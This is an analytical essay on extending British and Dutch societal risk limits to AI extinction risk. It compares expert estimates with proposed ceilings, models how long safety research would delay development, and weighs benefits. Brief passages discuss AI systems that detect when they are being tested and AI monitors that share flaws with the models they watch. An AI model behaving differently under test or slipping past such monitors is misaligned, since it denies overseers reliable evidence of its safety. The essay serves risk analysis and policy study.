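No regulator has extended a societal risk limit to AI, or to any other hazard that could kill billions of people. If extended that far, the British line would allow about a 1 in 830 billion chance per year of an AI disaster that kills everyone, and the Dutch line about 1 in 70 billion trillion. Some people who build AI put the risk at around 1% a year, so far above both lines that it makes no difference which one is used. It matters more whether anyone can measure the risk, how developers would share a limit, and whether the benefits of AI could justify a looser one.

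### The extended lines

The table extends the British line, F(N) = 0.01/N, and the old Dutch line, F(N) = 0.001/N², past the death tolls they were drawn for. The last column adjusts the Dutch line for an industry of ten developers. No regulator has endorsed these extrapolations.

| Deaths in one accident | British line, per year | Dutch line, per year | Dutch formula with ten developers, per year |
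|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹³ |
| 1 billion | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 8.3 billion (everyone) | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ |

The adjustment uses the formula that converts the Dutch flood committee's national cap into a limit line for each site. With 1,000 sites, the anchor constant C is 0.001. With ten developers, C is (3/(3 × √10))², or 0.1, so each developer is allowed 100 times the risk that a Dutch chemical site is. This change is small compared with the effect of the exponent, because raising α from 1 to 2 with C fixed lowers the limit for killing everyone by a factor of 8.3 billion.

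Even if the formula's policy factor were 100, the very generous value that TU Delft gives for mountaineering, the limit for each of ten developers would rise to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, which is still 75 times stricter than the British line.

### Estimates and proposed ceilings

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, gave a personal estimate of more than a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported the figure alongside others of 10%, 20% and higher. Hubinger's colleague Jacob Coxon had earlier resigned over the same danger (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Hubinger considered the current models low-risk, so on his view most of the danger lies in later years. Spread evenly, 10% in a decade is about 1% a year.

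The British line allows a 1% yearly chance of an accident that kills one person. An AI industry with a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone would exceed the line's limit for that many deaths by a factor of about 8 billion. It would cause 83 million expected deaths a year, more than the roughly 60 million people who now die each year from all causes.

Sceptical forecasts also exceed the limits. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with strong forecasting records gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. That is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or 40 million times the limit set by the British line.

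The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a limit on the risk of human extinction from AI. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he starts from an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown of 1 in 10 million a year and concludes that the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He adds that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a present risk of about 0.1% a year. In legal testimony the same month, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he gave a figure close to 1 in 100 million and compared it with the background risk from asteroids.

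Russell's ceiling is lenient by the standards of societal risk limits. Suppose a meltdown kills 1,000 people. Extinction would kill 8.3 million times as many, yet he lowers the permitted frequency only 10 to 100 times. On a limit line, that is an exponent α of between 0.14 and 0.29. The meltdown frequency he starts from, however, is stricter than real practice. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American reactor operators must show a frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year, and of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million.

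The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a much higher ceiling as an example. Its *How to pace the US frontier* makes tentative proposals for American regulation. One would cap the existential risk from each leading company at 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors (reported in Gan, 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*). This comes to about 11% per company over a year.

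| Estimate or ceiling | Yearly chance | Multiple of the British line | Multiple of the Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's example cap, one company | 11% | 94 billion | 8 × 10²¹ |
| Hubinger's estimate, spread evenly | 1% | 8 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| Forecasting tournament, median | 1 in 20,000 | 40 million | 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Russell's ceiling, upper end | 1 in 100 million | 8,300 | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
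| Russell's ceiling, lower end | 1 in a billion | 830 | 7 × 10¹³ |

The two lines are limits for a single site, and an entire industry might warrant a higher limit. Britain has roughly 1,400 major hazard sites. If AI were given their combined limit, the allowed chance of it killing everyone would be 1.7 in a billion a year, which is within Russell's range.

### Where the exponent would decide

The British and Dutch limits lead to different conclusions about extinction only if the estimated risk is between 1.5 × 10⁻²³ and 1.2 × 10⁻¹² a year. Any higher risk exceeds both limits. No published estimate of AI extinction risk both falls in this range and rests on more than a belief that extinction is impossible.

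Someone who thinks large accidents deserve less weight than their death toll suggests would reach the same conclusion. With the British anchor and an exponent α of 0.84, Rheinberger's figure for road accidents, the limit for killing everyone is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ a year. A risk of 1% is 200 million times that limit. It would pass only if α were about zero, so that the limit did not tighten as the toll rose.

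A 1% yearly chance of everyone dying would also exceed Britain's limit on individual risk to the public, which doesn't take the number of deaths into account. That limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, so the risk would be 100 times too high. The tournament forecasters' estimate of 1 in 20,000 is just inside the limit, where the ALARP duty applies. A British regulator who accepted that forecast could tolerate AI under the individual limit but not under a societal one.

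The exponent also matters for smaller disasters, whose scale is more familiar. If a developer estimates that its model adds 1 in 10 million a year to the chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, that added risk is a tenth of the British limit but 10,000 times the Dutch one. Before judging the model, a regulator would need to settle the argument about α and trust the estimate.

### Limits that no test could verify

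T years without a disaster give 95% confidence that the yearly frequency is below about 3/T. By this rule, confirming that AI meets the extended British limit for killing everyone would take about 2.5 trillion years without a disaster. Confirming Russell's 1 in 100 million a year would take 300 million years, and even the cap of 1% a month would take 25 years. Past survival is also poor evidence about extinction, because nobody would be alive to record a failure.

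Tests can only partly replace waiting. A million tests without a failure show that the failure rate is probably below 3 in a million per test, if the tests resemble real use. That condition may not hold for AI systems that can tell when they are being tested.

Engineers in other industries combine safeguards to show that accidents are very rare. If each of ten safeguards fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, all ten fail together with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. But if a single cause disables all ten once in 10,000 times, the probability is about 1 in 10,000, and the last seven safeguards barely reduce it. Common causes are a serious concern for AI because a developer may use one model to monitor another that learned from much of the same data, and the same flaw may cause both to fail.

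A more basic problem is deciding what counts as the accident. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats risk as hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability, and objects that "AI" is too vague to be the hazard. He also asks which outcomes could be similarly bad to extinction. An F-N curve cannot represent most of the candidates. If humans permanently lost control of their future but nobody died, N would be zero and the disaster would not appear on the graph. Some of the highest published figures concern these broader outcomes, so comparing them with a limit on deaths overstates how far they exceed it. But even if only one in 1,000 such outcomes killed everyone, a 1% yearly risk of them would be 8 million times the British line.

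### How far down the estimates reach

Most of the estimates people quote are personal judgements. Russell testified that he did not know where the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 25% came from, except that it was a best guess. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute without knowing how worried to be. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reasons that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives on average, so the work is worth doing even if the probability is unclear. His calculation counts every death equally, so it needs no aversion exponent.

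The disagreement is partly about what AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. More data on how often current systems fail would not settle that difference.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a more systematic way to produce estimates. They point out that a drug regulator knows what liver damage looks like and only has to find out how often a drug causes it, while nobody can list everything that AI might do. In their method, one team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 the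 government asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a specified street corner in Atlanta. Repeating the process identifies events that nobody had imagined, and a detailed account may also reveal that a frightening idea is implausible.

Carpenter and colleagues use a standard insurance model in which accidents happen at random at some average rate and each causes a random loss. Applied to deaths, the model gives an F-N curve in which F(N) is the rate of accidents multiplied by the chance that an accident kills N or more people. If AI caused one serious accident every ten years on average, for example, F(N) would be 0.1 per year multiplied by that chance. But the part of the curve that covers the deadliest accidents depends on an assumption that no data can check.

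- If the tolls follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1,000 deaths, accidents that kill at least 10,000 happen about once in 220,000 years, and the chance of killing everyone is effectively zero.
- If every such accident kills at least 1,000 people and one ten times as large is a tenth as likely, accidents that kill at least 10,000 happen once a century, and the yearly chance of killing everyone is about 1 in 80 million.

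A decade of records with one accident would fit both versions. Underwriters could still be useful for disasters that kill thousands, where they can compare AI with epidemics, cyberattacks and industrial accidents.

### What a stricter limit might cost in time

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how long a developer might need to meet a risk ceiling. He models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. He uses the AI Futures Project's judgements that, at full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. Without new safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times a ceiling of roughly 1% a month. If the developer devotes all its computing power to safety, the risk halves about every three months, so it would need 17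 months to comply.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much delay stricter limits would require. Gan does not make this calculation, which assumes that safety research never gets harder.

| Limit on the final model | Halvings needed | Time with all computing power on safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a month | 6 | 17 months |
| Russell, 1 in 100 million a year | 29 | 7 years |
| British line, extended | 42 | 10 years |
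| Dutch line, extended | 79 | 19 years |

The Dutch limit is 83 billion times stricter than the British one, but it less than doubles the delay if each halving of the risk takes the same time. Under that assumption, even the extended lines would be less absurd than they look. However, nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and the first few halvings may well be the easiest. Models already in use would also break the stricter limits throughout the delay.

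A country acting alone might not have ten years. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country stopped, its closest rival would catch up in about a year. Gan therefore allows 30 months, the original 18 plus a 12-month delay. To meet the 1% ceiling in that time, safety research must be at least 57% as productive as he assumes. Meeting any of the stricter limits would require an agreement between the rivals.

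### Dividing a limit among developers

A chemical plant endangers its own neighbours, so a limit on each plant roughly protects each town, but every AI developer endangers the same 8.3 billion people. Under the example cap of 1% a month, ten developers could each comply and still have a 70% combined chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, if their risks were independent.

A ceiling on the total avoids this, but someone has to divide it among companies. Equal shares would encourage a company to split in two, as with the chemical plant that sells one of its tanks. Shares in proportion to computing power would favour the largest companies. If regulators auctioned the shares, they would go to the developers who expect to earn the most from them, who may not be the ones whose work benefits the public most.

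Developers' risks are also unlikely to be independent, since companies copy each other's methods and attackers can use the same trick on several models. Suppose ten developers each have a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. If the accidents are independent, the industry can expect one about every 10,000 years. If all ten models fail together, it can expect one accident every 100,000 years that kills 10,000 people. In both cases, the expected deaths are the same, and with α = 1 the industry exceeds a single shared British line tenfold. With α = 2, failing together counts as ten times worse than failing separately. The exponent would therefore affect how much a regulator should value variety among AI systems, even where it does not change whether the industry meets the limit.

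### Benefits

A limit line ignores benefits, and this is a stronger objection for AI than for a chemical plant. Suppose AI could prevent 1% of the world's deaths, or 600,000 a year, but had a 1 in a billion chance each year of killing everyone. That risk amounts to 8.3 expected deaths a year. The extended British line would still prohibit the AI, because the risk is 830 times the limit. A regulator who counted every death equally would think that a terrible decision, but one who squared the toll would count the risk as 70 billion deaths and support the prohibition.

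The limit line also multiplies AI's risk by the 8.3 billion people exposed, but leaves out the possibility that they become richer or live longer. Someone at risk from a chlorine store usually gains little from it, and the store does not become more useful when more people move in next door. AI's benefits, however, could grow with the number of people exposed, because the people at risk may also be the ones who benefit.

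In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs AI's economic gains against the risk of extinction. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly chance of extinction, and society chooses how many years to run it before stopping for good. He initially values a year of life at six times a year's consumption. Running AI for another year then gains 10% of a year's consumption and loses an expected 6% (1% of six years' consumption), so it is worth starting. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. They should stop when it is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

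How soon that happens depends on the curvature, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a curvature of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, while at higher values each doubling adds less than the one before.

| Curvature | Years of running AI | Consumption multiplies by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
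| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

With a curvature of 2, unlimited wealth would raise well-being only a sixth above today's level, so people should not accept even a one-off risk above one in seven to get it. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the first year would bring a 12% loss and a 10% gain, so society should never start.

Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI also helps them live longer, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. In a simple version, people have a 1% chance of dying each year and discount the future by 1% a year, so their remaining life is worth 50 discounted years. If AI halved the death rate, their remaining life would be worth 67. They should then accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25%.

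Jones's yearly risk of 1% is the same as Hubinger's estimate spread evenly over time. At that risk, running AI for 40 years can be optimal in Jones's model, even though it exceeds the British line by a factor of 8 billion. The model does not include the number of people. Each person weighs their own chance of dying against their own gains, so the result is the same whether or not the other 8.3 billion would die too.

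The model's main weakness as a guide to policy is that it leaves out everyone who would have been born later, who for Kent or Parfit account for most of what extinction would destroy. It also treats the world as one average person, so it cannot represent someone who would rather keep their present life than gamble it for growth. An 80-year-old with cancer and a healthy 20-year-old might reasonably disagree about that gamble, but neither can opt out of the other's choice.

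Jones assumes that the risk from AI grows with every year it runs. Gan separates the danger of using a model, which accumulates over time, from the danger of creating a stronger one, which accumulates with progress. Slowing down increases the danger from use and doesn't change the danger from progress unless researchers use the time to make AI safer. If they do, society has a better option than stopping AI or running it at its present level of risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that even unlikely catastrophes justify large spending on safety, and that in some cases people should prefer not to develop AI that could cause them.

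Jones reaches a similar view on spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American output per head. If spending could remove that risk, this value would justify spending about 5% of output a year for 20 years. The calculation does not count future generations or give extra weight to large death tolls.

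Behrens and Özcan find that in nuclear power, food, medicine and aviation, government agencies commonly weigh a technology's benefits against its dangers before setting a limit on acceptable risk, then require companies to show that they meet it. A regulator could use a model like Jones's to set a limit for AI. Letting each developer make that calculation for itself would be harder to justify, because the developer's share of the gains is much larger than its share of the deaths.

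### Limits that a regulator could apply

A ban above some death toll would avoid the need for a slope. Hong Kong sets its ban for industrial sites at 1,000 deaths, and an AI regulator could choose a million. Since nobody can prove that a disaster is impossible, the ban would put the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to explain why its system could not cause such a disaster or why its safeguards would hold. The regulator would then decide whether to believe the explanation.

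For disasters smaller than those covered by the ban, a regulator could set a separate limit for each size. In remarks to NDTV, Russell has urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. A table of limits for 50, 1,000 and 100,000 deaths would be a stepped F-N limit. Underwriters and engineers have something to compare AI with in this range, so the exponent could affect real decisions. Koessler and colleagues advise that such thresholds should inform decisions about AI but not determine them until the estimates improve.

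For the largest disasters, a shared ceiling would need to limit the total risk over time as well as the rate. A company that stayed at 1% a month for Gan's 30 months would run a 26% chance of catastrophe without breaking the rule. Extinction can happen only once, so a fixed risk budget for the whole period, which developers use up as they go, suits the danger better than a limit that resets each month.

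Any ceiling requires assessors to measure the hazard. Gan compares a ceiling with rules that a regulator could enforce by checking how companies use their computers, such as a pause in work on stronger models or a minimum share of computing power for safety research. A ceiling fixes the risk, but the length of the delay is unknown. The delay is predictable under the other rules, though they leave the remaining risk unknown. In his scenario, a developer that works only on safety at first and then resumes its original schedule can reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The remaining 8% is billions of times more than the extended British line would allow.
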